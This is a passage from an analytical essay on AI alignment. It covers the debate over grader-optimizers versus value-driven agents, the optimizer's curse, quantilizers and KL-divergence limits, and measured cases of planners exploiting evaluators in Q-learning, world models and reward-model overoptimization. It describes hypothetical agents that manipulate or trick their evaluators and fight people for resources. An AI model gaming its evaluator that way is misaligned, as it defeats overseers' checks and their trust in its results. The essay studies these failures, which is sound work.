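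Byrnes's main objection was that either design can put the AI in conflict with the person who builds it. Suppose he wants diamonds. If he builds a grader-optimizer, the evaluator's idea of a diamond may differ from his, and the AI will find plans that exploit the difference. An AI that values diamonds has the same problem, because its own idea of a diamond may differ from his. It will find plans that exploit that difference, and think it has found a brilliant way to make lots of diamonds. Byrnes wrote that the conflict is "still there" but "just off-stage," because the description of an AI with diamond values no longer mentions the designer.

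The quartz plan shows what he means. If an agent's concept of a diamond covers any hard, clear and shiny stone, it hasn't fooled itself, by its own standards, when it buys quartz. Shah described how an agent might acquire such a concept. During training, the designers might reward it for thinking "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", because that thought led to diamonds at the time. Much later, when the agent has far more power, it covers the universe in clear quartz.

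After talking further with Byrnes, Turner concluded that their apparent disagreement came from his own unclear writing, which led to the clarification of December 2022. They seem to agree on whether a good agent may contain an evaluator.

Turner addressed the conflict with the designer in a reply to someone else who raised a similar point. If he likes lattes and his child likes mochas, he said, it doesn't follow that the child is searching for places where their tastes differ. He also imagined two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one who prefers pink stones and one who prefers white. He expects that superintelligent versions of both would make diamonds, while an AI that wanted high evaluations of diamonds would not. He therefore thinks a slightly odd taste in diamonds is much closer to the designer's goal than a desire for evaluations is.

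The comparison works because pink and white diamonds are both diamonds. But an agent that values clear stones in general, including quartz, could be as useless to the designer as one that values readings. Turner accepted that such cases exist, giving the example of an AI that values paperclips, but said they aren't cases of the optimizer's curse. He is right, because the agent hasn't overrated anything by its own standards, but the designer may still not get diamonds.

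### Structure and motive

These exchanges mix two questions, whether the planner contains an evaluator that can be wrong and whether the planner aims at the evaluator's output.

Byrnes made nearly the same distinction and accused Turner of blurring it. An agent may list several plans while another part of it grades them. It may also model its own evaluator and favor plans that would make that evaluator give high grades. Byrnes thinks everyone does the first, almost by definition, because people do what they feel motivated to do. He thinks only hedonists do the second, because they aim to feel good about their own thoughts. Turner replied that he had kept expecting to find a disagreement and hadn't really found one.

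The diamond agent shows why both questions matter. Suppose two agents share the flawed evaluator that mistakes quartz for diamonds. One wants diamonds and the other wants a high reading from the evaluator. They might score three plans as follows.

| Plan | Real diamonds | Score if the agent wants diamonds | Score if the agent wants a high reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow diamonds from gas | 650 | 650 | 650 |
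| Buy quartz | 0 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Exploit a bug in the evaluator | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

If the only plans the two agents think of are growing diamonds and buying quartz, both buy quartz, so wanting the right thing doesn't protect an agent from a bad evaluator. Only the agent that wants a high reading has a reason to exploit the bug. An agent can also have this motive without an internal evaluator. For example, a press operator might do whatever pleases the inspector out of habit, without comparing plans.

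When the problem is only structural, designers can treat it like any other source of error. They can improve the evaluator on the plans it is likely to receive, keep the generator from proposing strange plans, or have the agent test one stone before it orders a truckload. These repairs work less well on a grader-optimizer, because it will look for the next flaw. If an agent that wants diamonds learns of a bug in its evaluator, it has a reason to distrust high readings. The same information can make a grader-optimizer behave worse, because exploiting the bug is a way to get the high readings it wants.

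This is why Turner rejects attempts to patch the design. When a commenter on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* proposed using many different evaluators at once, he replied that the agent would still try to trick every one of them. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an agent of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is reasonably smarter than the agent. He offers no measurements to support these estimates.

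Shah thinks an agent's motives matter less than this suggests, because he is concerned with outcomes. If the designers fail badly enough, a grader-optimizer will manipulate its evaluator, and a value-driven agent will fight people for resources to serve its inhuman values. He also thinks Turner's evaluators are needlessly easy to fool. A good evaluator could examine all the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan, and reject any plan that makes the agent much more capable without also improving the evaluator.

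One of Turner's defenders in the thread conceded that it isn't obvious which kind of agent is more promising, but made an argument that Shah's answer doesn't fully address. A grader-optimizer is useful only while something outside it stops it from deceiving people, and that restraint has to hold for as long as the system runs, while an agent with good values wouldn't need it. The difficulty is knowing that the agent's values are good, and Turner and Shah mostly differ there over how hard the task is. Turner's summary of the disagreement is that he considers instilling values moderately hard to hard and instilling a desire for evaluations "very very hard", while he takes Shah to think both are hard.

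Training can also push an agent toward its evaluator's errors even when the agent has no such motive. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organization FAR AI, considers AI systems that help train or check a main system. It argues that the main system is more likely to exploit a helper if it is trained to optimize the helper's output, and less likely if it is trained toward a goal largely independent of that output. The risk also depends on how capable the main system is and how much computing power it has for finding an exploit.

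The same reasoning applies to the generator in Turner's program. If designers train it by rewarding every modification that the evaluator accepts, it will learn to make suggestions like the quartz, even though no part of the agent represents the evaluator or wants a high score. If they reward it only after a jeweler has counted the finished stones, suggestions like the quartz will become rarer. Turner's code doesn't specify how the generator learned, so it could describe a fairly safe agent or a dangerous one.

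## How search breadth and proposal priors set the pressure on an evaluator

Two agents with the same flawed evaluator can face very different risks. One might score three plans from a generator that rarely produces strange ones, while the other scores a million from a generator that produces almost anything. We can use fairly simple probability to work out how much each difference matters and where a limit on search stops helping.

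### The optimizer's curse

An agent's choices can disappoint even if its evaluator has no flaw as bad as the one about quartz. James Smith and Robert Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that when an evaluator's errors on any given plan average zero, the score of the plan the agent picks still tends to be too high.

If B is the best plan and C is the plan the agent picks, then C's score must be at least as high as B's, because otherwise the agent would have picked B. But C is worth no more than B, so C's score overstates its worth by at least as much as B's score overstates B's. B is the same plan whatever scores the evaluator gives, so B's error averages zero, and C's error must average zero or more. C's error averages more than zero if the agent ever picks a plan worse than B.

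To see how large the effect can be, suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an error, and both come independently from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 1). Value and error then contribute equally to the spread of scores, so a high score is on average half value and half error. The agent scores n plans and takes the best:

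| Plans scored | Expected score of the winner | Expected true value | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

If the average plan makes 400 diamonds and one unit is worth 100 diamonds, an agent that scores three plans expects about 520 diamonds and gets 460. An agent that scores 1,000 plans expects 858 and gets 629. Its shortfall grows from about 60 diamonds to 229, but it still ends up with more diamonds. So Turner and Wei Dai are both right: considering more options selects more strongly for errors, and an agent with a decent evaluator still gains from considering more.

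Smith and Winkler recommend pulling each score toward what is typical for plans of that kind. Here the agent should halve each score's distance from 400, which turns the forecast of 858 into the correct 629. If all plans are equally hard to judge, this corrects the forecast without changing the ranking, but if some are harder to judge than others, it can change which plan the agent chooses. Suppose errors on strange plans are three times as large, so that the agent should keep only a tenth of their scores' distance from 400. A strange plan that scores 900 is then worth 450, and an ordinary plan that scores 600 is worth 500, so the agent should pick the ordinary one.

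The remedy requires a good estimate of how unreliable each score is. If the agent overestimates how reliably it can score some unusual kind of plan, a wide search will tend to find plans of that kind.

### When large errors are common

Wider search always helps in the bell-curve model, because extreme errors are as rare as extreme values. A score of 10 could come from a value of 5 and an error of 5, or from a value of 0 and an error of 10, but the first is about 72 billion times as likely. A plan with a very high score therefore probably has a high value too.

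That changes if the errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning that very large errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x² for any x above 1. An error above 10 then occurs once in 100 plans, while a true value above 5 still occurs only once in about 3.5 million. Among a million plans, the largest error will typically be around 1,000 and the best true value around 5. The winner is nearly always the plan with the largest error, and its true value is close to that of a plan picked at random. Scoring a handful of plans still helps, but as the search widens, the winner's expected true value eventually falls back toward the average.

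Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) call this outcome *Catastrophic Goodhart* in their paper of that name, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once people make it a target. They studied language models trained against a learned scoring model. The scoring models they measured looked light-tailed, meaning closer to the bell curve, but they warned that future ones might not be.

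The gain from wider search vanishes only if true value lacks a heavy tail of its own. Some long projects probably have one, since a new kind of press might be worth a thousand ordinary improvements. An enormous score could then reflect either a plan's true value or the evaluator's error, and wider search may keep helping.

Capping the score doesn't necessarily help either. If the maximum were 1,000, the quartz plan would still get it and beat the plan to grow diamonds from gas, which scores 650.

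### Rare exploits

A simpler model fits the quartz plan better. It assumes that the evaluator is accurate except on a few exploits, which outscore all other plans, and that each generated plan has probability ε of being an exploit. If the agent draws n plans independently, the probability that at least one is an exploit is 1 − (1 − ε)^n, which is roughly nε when n is much smaller than 1/ε.

| Plans scored | Exploits are one plan in a million | Exploits are one plan in a billion |
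|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 in a million | 3 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 in 1,000 |

A prior that makes exploits a thousand times rarer lets the agent score a thousand times as many plans at the same risk. The risk therefore depends on the quality of the agent's plan generator as well as the number of plans it considers. If one in ten of the generator's suggestions were an exploit, an agent that considered only three plans would encounter an exploit in 27% of its decisions. An agent that scored a million plans from a better generator could be much safer.

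The risk also accumulates over many small searches. An agent that scores three plans per decision scores a million plans in about 333,000 decisions, and by then it too has a 63% chance of having met an exploit. But each exploit spoils only one of those decisions, and the agent can often notice the mistake and recover. By contrast, an agent that scores a million plans for a single decision has a 63% chance of spoiling the only decision it makes. The first agent loses its advantage if a single mistake is irreversible, for example if it sells the workshop to pay for the quartz.

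In response to Turner, Wei Dai argued that people consider few plans at a time, yet keep inventing dangerous ideologies, often while sincerely trying to answer hard questions. He added that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as that society, and so might encounter dangerous ideas just as often. Turner had blamed most such cases on people who design ideas to win converts. He accepted that the history of religions was some evidence that dangerous thoughts are more common than he had assumed, but he didn't think it affected his objection to agents that search every plan.

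### Rules that limit the pressure

Designers who can't remove an evaluator's errors can still limit how far its scores move the agent away from the prior. A common measure of that distance is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. To calculate it, one divides the probability that the agent chooses each plan by the probability the prior gave it, takes the logarithm, and averages these logarithms over the agent's choices. The divergence is zero if the agent ignores the scores, and grows as the agent favors plans that the prior made unlikely.

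Suppose the agent draws n plans independently and takes the best. The divergence is then at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive this, let u be the fraction of the prior that scores below a given plan. The plan wins only if the other n − 1 draws all score below it, so selection multiplies its probability by n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winning plans gives the formula. The formula is exact when no two plans tie, and ties can only lower the divergence. The divergence is 0.43 for three plans, 5.9 for a thousand and 12.8 for a million.

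The factor itself is more useful than its average because it never exceeds n. Taking the best of n therefore can't make any plan more than n times as likely as it was under the prior, however much the evaluator overrates it.

Another approach is to subtract a penalty. The designers choose a number β and look for the distribution over plans with the highest average score minus β times the divergence. The best distribution gives each plan a probability proportional to

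prior × exp(score/β)

Any other distribution falls short of this one by β times its divergence from it, which is never negative. The result assumes that these products have a finite sum over all plans, which can fail when scores have a heavy tail.

Suppose the diamond agent's generator suggests the press 60% of the time, the gas method about 40%, and quartz one time in a million. Their scores are 400, 650 and 90,000. Without quartz, setting β to 100 would make the agent choose gas 89% of the time, which is a sensible use of the scores. With quartz included, the formula multiplies quartz's one-in-a-million probability by e^900, and the agent practically always buys quartz. Raising β to 10,000 reduces quartz to under 1%, but gas then stays at about 40%, so the scores barely affect the choice between gas and the press. Taking the best of three suggested plans would work much better here. Because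 this rule uses only the order of the scores and not their size, as the penalty formula does, the agent would choose gas 78% of the time and quartz three times in a million.

An agent can also exploit the evaluator while diverging little from the prior. One that follows the prior 99% of the time and buys quartz the other 1% has a divergence of only 0.08, well below that of best-of-three sampling. Yet its average score rises from about 500 to about 1,400 while it makes slightly fewer diamonds. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily small divergence and an arbitrarily high average score but achieve no more true value than the model they started from.

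Jessica Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposed a rule that limits expected harm regardless of the size of the scores. A *quantilizer* ranks the plans in its prior by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks at random from those in proportion to their prior probability. If q is 1%, the rule can make a plan at most 100 times as likely as before. The expected harm of any kind is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if plans were drawn straight from the prior. If drawing from the prior would cause $50 of damage on average, the quantilizer would cause at most $5,000. Nobody has to know in advance which plans are harmful, but the limit is useful only if $5,000 of damage is acceptable, and it holds only if benefits aren't subtracted from harms in the average.

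Long plans can weaken this guarantee. If an agent quantilizes each of 12 steps separately with q = 0.1, a particular sequence can become up to 10^12 times as likely as under the prior. Applying the rule once to complete plans limits the factor to ten, but the agent then gets little help from its evaluator.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay on applying the rule to models that learn to generate data like their training data, argues that this help is too small to justify the computation it takes. Picking from the top 1/1,000 adds only about ten bits of selection, and the obvious method has to generate and score around a thousand plans. With the same method, the 30 bits that the 12-step problem required would take about a billion samples, unless the generator supplied most of those bits. The essay concludes that designers would probably get more capability from bigger models and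 longer training. A reader replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems built without a generative model, in cases where the training data is safe and the task needs little filtering. They were never meant, the reader said, to make generative models themselves safer.

### Whether conditional sampling is a kind of argmax

Perhaps a planner could learn what plans usually look like and draw a typical one from those that succeed, instead of searching for the highest-scoring plan. This approach is called *control as inference*. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (2025) describes it as building a model that generates actions or whole sequences of actions, conditioning the model on the goal, and deriving the policy from the result. Conditioning on success means discarding every plan that fails and keeping the rest in their original proportions.

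People discussing Turner's argument disagreed about whether this differs meaningfully from argmax. One commenter thought the brain works a bit like an image generator guided by a classifier. In his analogy, the generator produces plausible plans, and the classifier nudges it toward ones that accomplish the goal. Without the generator, he said, the highest-scoring plan would be "nonsensical adversarial noise". Charles Foster agreed that drawing a sample and finding a maximum are different procedures with different results.

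Another commenter cited the penalty formula to argue that conditional sampling is basically argmax with a penalty for departing from the prior. He admitted that the match wasn't exact, because conditioning multiplies each plan's prior probability by one or zero, depending on whether the plan succeeds, while the formula multiplies it by a positive number that varies smoothly with the score. After a private exchange, Foster accepted a version of the claim. The conditional distribution is the closest one to the prior that contains only successes, so it solves a maximization problem over distributions. But Foster didn't think this made drawing one plan equivalent to finding the best plan.

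A commenter in the thread gave a counterexample in which someone wants GPT-3, a language model, to write a 600-token essay praising a company (a token is a word or part of one). One method is to have GPT-3 write five essays and keep the one that a classifier rates most positive. Another is to score every possible essay by its positivity, with a penalty for being improbable under GPT-3, and take the highest-scoring one. The commenter expected the first method to give a reasonable essay and the second to give "good" repeated 600 times.

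He suggested two reasons. First, GPT-3 learned to predict one token at a time, so it may badly overestimate the probability of some strange complete essays. Second, even a perfect model of language could have the problem. Suppose each token of a 600-token natural essay has about a one in eight chance of coming next. Any particular natural essay then has a probability of about 1 in 8^600. If there is a one in a million chance of falling into a loop of "good", and each repetition has a 99% chance of continuing, the repetitive essay has a far higher probability, roughly one in 400 million. A sampler would still almost never write it, because there are so many natural essays that together they have nearly all the probability.

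The reply in the thread was that the penalty applies to distributions and can't be replaced by a penalty on single essays. If one essay in 20 is positive enough, a sampler that chooses among all of those in proportion to the prior has a penalty of log 20, or about 3. For a sampler that always writes "good good good", the penalty is about 20, even though that essay is more probable than any of the others. This correction seems right, and it answers the counterexample to the formula. It also supports Foster, because the formula describes an agent that draws at random from a distribution rather than searching for the single best plan.

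Sampling can be done exactly with an argmax. An agent adds an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each plan's probability, then chooses the plan with the highest total. Each plan is then chosen with exactly its original probability. The random numbers prevent the repetitive essay from being chosen every time, so an argmax in an agent's code doesn't show that the agent is looking for extreme plans.

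An agent can reach the same result as a full search without listing plans. In another exchange, a commenter described an agent that samples possible futures with the probabilities given by the penalty formula. In some world models, a clever algorithm can do this without going through the futures one by one, and the result is exactly the same. He added that when an agent's limits make it miss some plans, there is no reason to expect the missed plans to be the adversarial ones.

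Conditioning can also make an agent less competent. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* gives the example of a mountain race, with equal prior probability on every move and a reward at the end of each route. In a similar example with diamonds, suppose one method has ten settings, of which one always works and nine never do, and another method works half the time at any setting. Choosing settings at random would succeed 10% of the time with the first method and 50% with the second, so a model conditioned on success picks the second method five times in six. But if it had picked the first, it would have conditioned its choice of setting on success too, found the right one and succeeded every time. An argmax planner with the same knowledge would always pick the first method.

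### Where a safe prior comes from

All these limits are relative to the prior, so they protect the agent only if the prior is fairly safe. Designers could get such a prior by training the generator to imitate human plans, most of which are harmless.

One worry is that a very good imitator would predict a person's next action almost with certainty, leaving nothing to select from. Any extra variety from a weaker imitator would come from its mistakes. One reply is that much of what people do depends on what happens to come to mind, so designers could vary the starting conditions to get a range of plans the person might have made.

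Imitation also copies human limits and errors. An agent that only imitates won't produce plans that no person would have thought of, even good ones. Some human plans are also safe mainly because people rarely carry them out. For example, a person might try to build a powerful AI that maximizes some score, and an evaluator could easily rate that plan highly.

Designers could instead train the generator on the plans that the evaluator picks, but then the evaluator's errors quickly enter the prior. Suppose the agent takes the best of ten plans, and the designers retrain the generator to produce plans like the winners. After six rounds, if the generator copies the winners perfectly each time, its plans are distributed like the best of a million plans from the original prior. Plans that exploit the evaluator's errors started at one in a million and now make up 63% of the generator's output, even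 before the agent compares any plans.

This suggests that designers should count selection over a system's whole history. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* raises the possibility of deliberately controlling the pressure to avoid potentially adversarial inputs. Its example is iterated distillation and amplification, in which a model learns to imitate the answers a person reaches with help from several copies of the model. Training on a jeweler's count of real stones is slower, which may make it safer, since each real trial takes time and tests only one plan.

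### Whether a novel problem forces the planner into its tails

A safe prior is little use if it contains almost no solutions. Suppose a fraction g of the generator's plans really solve the problem, a fraction ε are exploits, and the evaluator passes both. An agent that keeps drawing plans until one passes will end up with an exploit with probability

ε / (ε + g)

On a familiar problem, one plan in ten might work. If one plan in a million is an exploit, the agent picks an exploit about once in 100,000 tries. On a very novel problem, perhaps only one plan in a billion works, and the same agent with the same evaluator picks an exploit 99.9% of the time. Conditional sampling gives the same figures because it also draws from the plans that pass. So sampling instead of using argmax, which makes a large difference for the essays, doesn't protect against exploits that are more common than solutions.

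The commenter who argued with Foster said that the interesting cases come from conditioning on something extremely improbable. Foster expected this to produce mostly nonsense, for reasons like the optimizer's curse, while the commenter thought a more capable AI might find plans with large and robust effects. In this model, either could be right, depending on whether g or ε is larger.

The agent can also stop early. If it scores at most 1,000 plans on the very novel problem, it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding an exploit and a one in a million chance of finding a solution. Otherwise it finds nothing and can report that it failed. The limit keeps the agent fairly safe but almost always leaves the problem unsolved. One commenter made the same complaint about quantilizers, that they let designers trade capability against safety but don't solve the safety problem.

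The pessimistic figure assumes that the generator stays the same as the problem gets harder. An engineer who understands how crystals grow will suggest far more workable presses than a beginner, and need not suggest quartz any more often. If better understanding raised g from one in a billion to one in a thousand and left exploits at one in a million, the chance of choosing an exploit would fall from 99.9% to about 0.1%. But knowing more about crystals also helps an engineer make convincing fakes. If both fractions rose by the same factor, the agent would find a passing plan much sooner, but that plan would be just as likely to be an exploit.

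## Measured cases of planners exploiting their own evaluators

The error rates in the quartz calculations were invented. To measure how much harm selection does in practice, researchers need a system that chooses by an imperfect score and a reliable way to check the actual value of its choices. They have both in games, simulated robots and language models. In the experiments so far, the systems either used a score to choose between options or were trained to score highly. Nobody has shown that any of them made plans about its evaluator, as a grader-optimizer would.

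### Overestimated actions

In *Q-learning*, an agent learns by trial and error how much future reward to expect from each action. After taking an action, the agent moves its prediction for that action toward the reward it just received plus its highest prediction for the next step. Because of the optimizer's curse, that highest prediction is usually too high.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated by how much. If n actions are equally good and each prediction has an independent error spread evenly between −ε and ε, the highest prediction is too high by an average of

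ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

If five actions are equally good and each prediction is off by up to 0.1, the highest prediction will be too high by about 0.07 on average. The agent then uses that inflated prediction to correct the one for the step before, so the error spreads backward along the route. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that, under pessimistic assumptions, an agent with five actions per step can learn a 60-step route only if its errors stay below about 0.009, on a scale where reaching the goal is worth 1. They also trained a simulated robot to drive around an obstacle. In one of the less successful versions, predictions were often too high by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1. They expected less trouble in board games, where few moves are nearly as good as the best one.

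*Double Q-learning*, a 2010 paper by Hado van Hasselt, tested standard Q-learning on roulette. The agent could bet a dollar in 170 ways, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or stop playing for a payoff of $0. After 100,000 rounds of updates, it valued every bet at more than $22. An agent that trusted these predictions would never stop betting. The agent compared only 171 actions, so wide search can't explain an error this large. Most of it comes from feedback between predictions. Each update included 95% of the next step's predicted value, so a constant overestimate of $1 per step would eventually add $19.

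Van Hasselt's remedy is to learn two sets of predictions from separate experience. One set picks the action that looks best, and the other estimates its value. An overestimate in the first set is unlikely to recur in the second, so the value is no longer too high on average, though it can be too low.

The same problem affects neural networks. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, found that DQN, a network trained by Q-learning, overestimated its future rewards in all 49 Atari games they tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the agent's scores dropped as its predictions rose sharply. In Pong, it overestimated slightly but still played optimally. A version that partly separates choosing an action from estimating its value raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7% of a human player's, though it did worse on some games, such as Centipede.

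That version values actions with an older copy of the same network, so the two share many errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) trained two sets of predictions instead. This reduced the overestimation further and beat the earlier version on 47 of 57 games. All these agents used their evaluators only to select actions. The harm from overestimation ranged from none in Pong to a collapse in play, and ordinary statistical corrections reduced the overestimation.

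### Flaws in learned world models

An agent can also go wrong by trusting its predictions of what a plan will do. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained a neural network to imitate a part of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs at the player, then trained a small controller entirely inside this imitation. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the controller learned to extinguish the fireballs, which is impossible in the real game. Making the imitation more random helped, because it made tricks that depend on one exact error less reliable.

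This controller didn't compare plans while it played. An evolutionary algorithm had scored many controllers during training and kept the best, so the selection that found the flaw happened outside the agent. The trick earned a high score in the imitation but was useless in the real game.

Other systems search at decision time. A common planner for robots draws many action sequences at random, predicts the result of each, and draws new ones close to the best. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measured how often such planners end up with a plan that exploits an error in a published world model. The rates in three comparisons were 52%, 16% and 7%. Limiting the size of the actions reduced the first rate to 37% and the third to 1%, but left the second at 16%.

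*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) varied how strictly a planner followed an evaluator's scores. The planner considered 256 variations on a plan from a policy that imitated demonstrations, and scored them with an evaluator trained on preferences between examples of behavior. Following the scores more strictly worsened the true result on every task except opening a window. Results worsened fastest with an evaluator trained on only 300 human judgments. With a perfect evaluator, following the scores more strictly maintained or improved the result on all tasks but one, so most of the damage came from errors in the trained evaluator's scores.

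The errors hurt the results in two ways. On the drawer task, the evaluator's score for the robot's actual behavior rose sharply while the true result fell, because the planner had found states that the evaluator overrated, much like the quartz. On another task, and with the human judgments, the evaluator's score for the executed behavior fell along with the true result. The evaluator rated plans highly when the planner chose them but rated the resulting behavior lower, which is the optimizer's curse.

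The planner's results also depended on how it generated candidates. Random changes made the imitated plans worse by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations on average, and selecting by the learned scores recovered only part of that loss. On the window task, the changes made them worse by only 0.33, and selection gained 0.7 to 1.0. So the planner did well only when its candidates were nearly as good as the plan it started from.

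### Remedies for a planner that trusts its model too much

Learned models are most problematic where they have little data. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) notes that a planner using such a model cannot correct its mistakes there by trial and error, as an agent that learns directly from the world can.

One remedy is to predict only a few steps ahead, so that errors have less time to build up. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) trained policies on predictions that started from real situations, and found that single-step predictions were surprisingly hard to beat. For a simulated hopping robot, returns in the model closely tracked returns in the real environment, which suggests that the policy wasn't exploiting the model.

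But an agent that predicts only a few steps ahead can't tell whether it is making progress toward a distant goal. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that never checked the real outcome succeeded in 23% of episodes when it predicted five steps ahead and 36% when it predicted thirty. Letting the five-step planner observe the outcome and replan after every step raised its success rate to only 30%. Short predictions therefore work poorly on long-horizon problems unless the agent has another way to judge progress.

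Another remedy is to train several world models and distrust plans for which their predictions differ. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018) found that using several models was essential to its method, because policies trained on a single model suffered from that model's errors. *MOPO* (2020) subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the model's predictions are uncertain. It compared two ways of estimating uncertainty, and both did significantly better than no penalty. The penalty can't help with an error that all the models share, because their predictions will agree.

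Designers can also carry out the planner's plans and retrain the model on the results. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) does this for planners that repeatedly adjust a plan in whatever direction raises its score. These planners tend to produce actions unlike anything in the model's training data, so the retraining teaches the model about the situations in which the planner uses it.

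Even planners of this kind don't always exploit their evaluators. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) tested whether a more systematic optimizer exploits a model more than random sampling does. All the planners overestimated their returns by about the same amount, because the value estimates were optimistic by design, and the paper found no evidence that combining the optimizer with sampling made the overestimation worse.

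In all these experiments, the planners used their models to select plans, and exploiting the models was not their objective. The harm to the task was often large, since a robot that follows an adversarial plan fails, but it did not extend beyond the task.

### When looking further ahead makes play worse

A chess program that uses *minimax* looks a fixed number of moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. It then works backward, assuming that it will choose the highest score on its own turns and its opponent will choose the lowest. Searching deeper normally makes such a program stronger. In 1979 the computer scientist Dana Nau wrote a dissertation on how search depth affects the quality of decisions, and he and others later showed that in some games, searching deeper makes a program choose worse moves. Researchers call this *game-tree pathology*.

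This can happen in a game where each player always has two moves. A position is lost for the player to move if both moves lead to positions the opponent can win. If the evaluator independently misjudges each of those positions 10% of the time, the program recognizes the loss only when both judgments are right, so its error rate rises from 10% to 19%. Search can also reduce errors, because if both moves win, the program misses the win only when it misjudges both resulting positions, which happens 1% of the time.

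Which effect is stronger depends on the game. Small error rates grow by roughly half for every two extra levels of search if the values of neighboring positions are unrelated and, at every depth, about 62% of positions are wins for the player to move.

Most real games don't show this pathology. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) describes a 2010 analysis by Nau and colleagues, which found pathology strongest when players have many moves to choose from, nearby positions have unrelated values, and the evaluator can give only a few different scores. Chess has many moves, but positions a move or two apart usually have similar prospects, and chess programs use finely graded scores. The analysis still found pathology in certain parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah.

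Chess games can end early, so a program sometimes finds a checkmate and no longer has to rely on an estimate. In his 1985 paper *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, Bruce Abramson ran the same program with two evaluators. One recognized wins only at the bottom of the tree, and the other recognized them at various depths. Deeper search hurt the program with the first evaluator but not with the second.

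These programs also used their evaluators only for selection, and the harm in real games was small. A long project is at more risk if small changes to a plan can reverse its outcome and nothing along the way gives a definite answer. An early checkmate gives a chess program such an answer, and a test stone from a new press does roughly the same for the diamond agent.

### Selecting answers with a learned reward model

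Companies train language models partly on people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as answers are selected more strongly for a high reward-model score. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's labels, used the smaller models to select answers, and then scored those answers with the large one. They called the large model's score the gold score.

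They selected in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell while the small model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model, the gold score followed these curves:

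- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β the later decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the gain has fallen to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve to experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they allowed more selection before the gain declined.

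If the errors followed a bell curve, the gold score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better, which could be true of ordinary answers but not of extremely long ones.

Reinforcement learning moved the language model much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. They looked more alike when compared at equal scores from the small reward model. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between the two scores at first, but it reached a higher peak. These results give little reason to think that scoring candidates at decision time is inherently more dangerous than training a policy toward the same score. Penalizing divergence had only the same effect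 as stopping earlier.

The gap between the two scores, which measures exploitation, was almost the same for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights. This is some evidence against the premise that more capable generators exploit the reward model more, but it comes from only two model sizes. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

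In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in methods that train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. They compared the model's answers with human ones, using GPT-4 as the judge, and the reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results well.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much preference data helps, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a stand-in judge with 70 billion weights, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and selected from up to 8,192 answers per question. The best gold score each reward model could achieve at any amount of selection grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional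 to √log M, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, would raise it by only about 40%.

The exact shape is uncertain. For the smallest reward models, log M fitted almost as well as its square root, and slightly better when the judgments were noisy. The square root fitted better for the larger models. The theory behind the rule also implies that the best divergence grows with log M, so for best-of-n the number of answers worth comparing grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data. An agent that searches more widely than its evaluator's data can support would then start to lose its gains.

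Best-of-n uses the reward model only to choose among answers. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to score highly, but these experiments don't show that the model adopted a high score as a goal. The result was a worse answer, which is a modest harm.

### A flaw that Go programs didn't find in themselves

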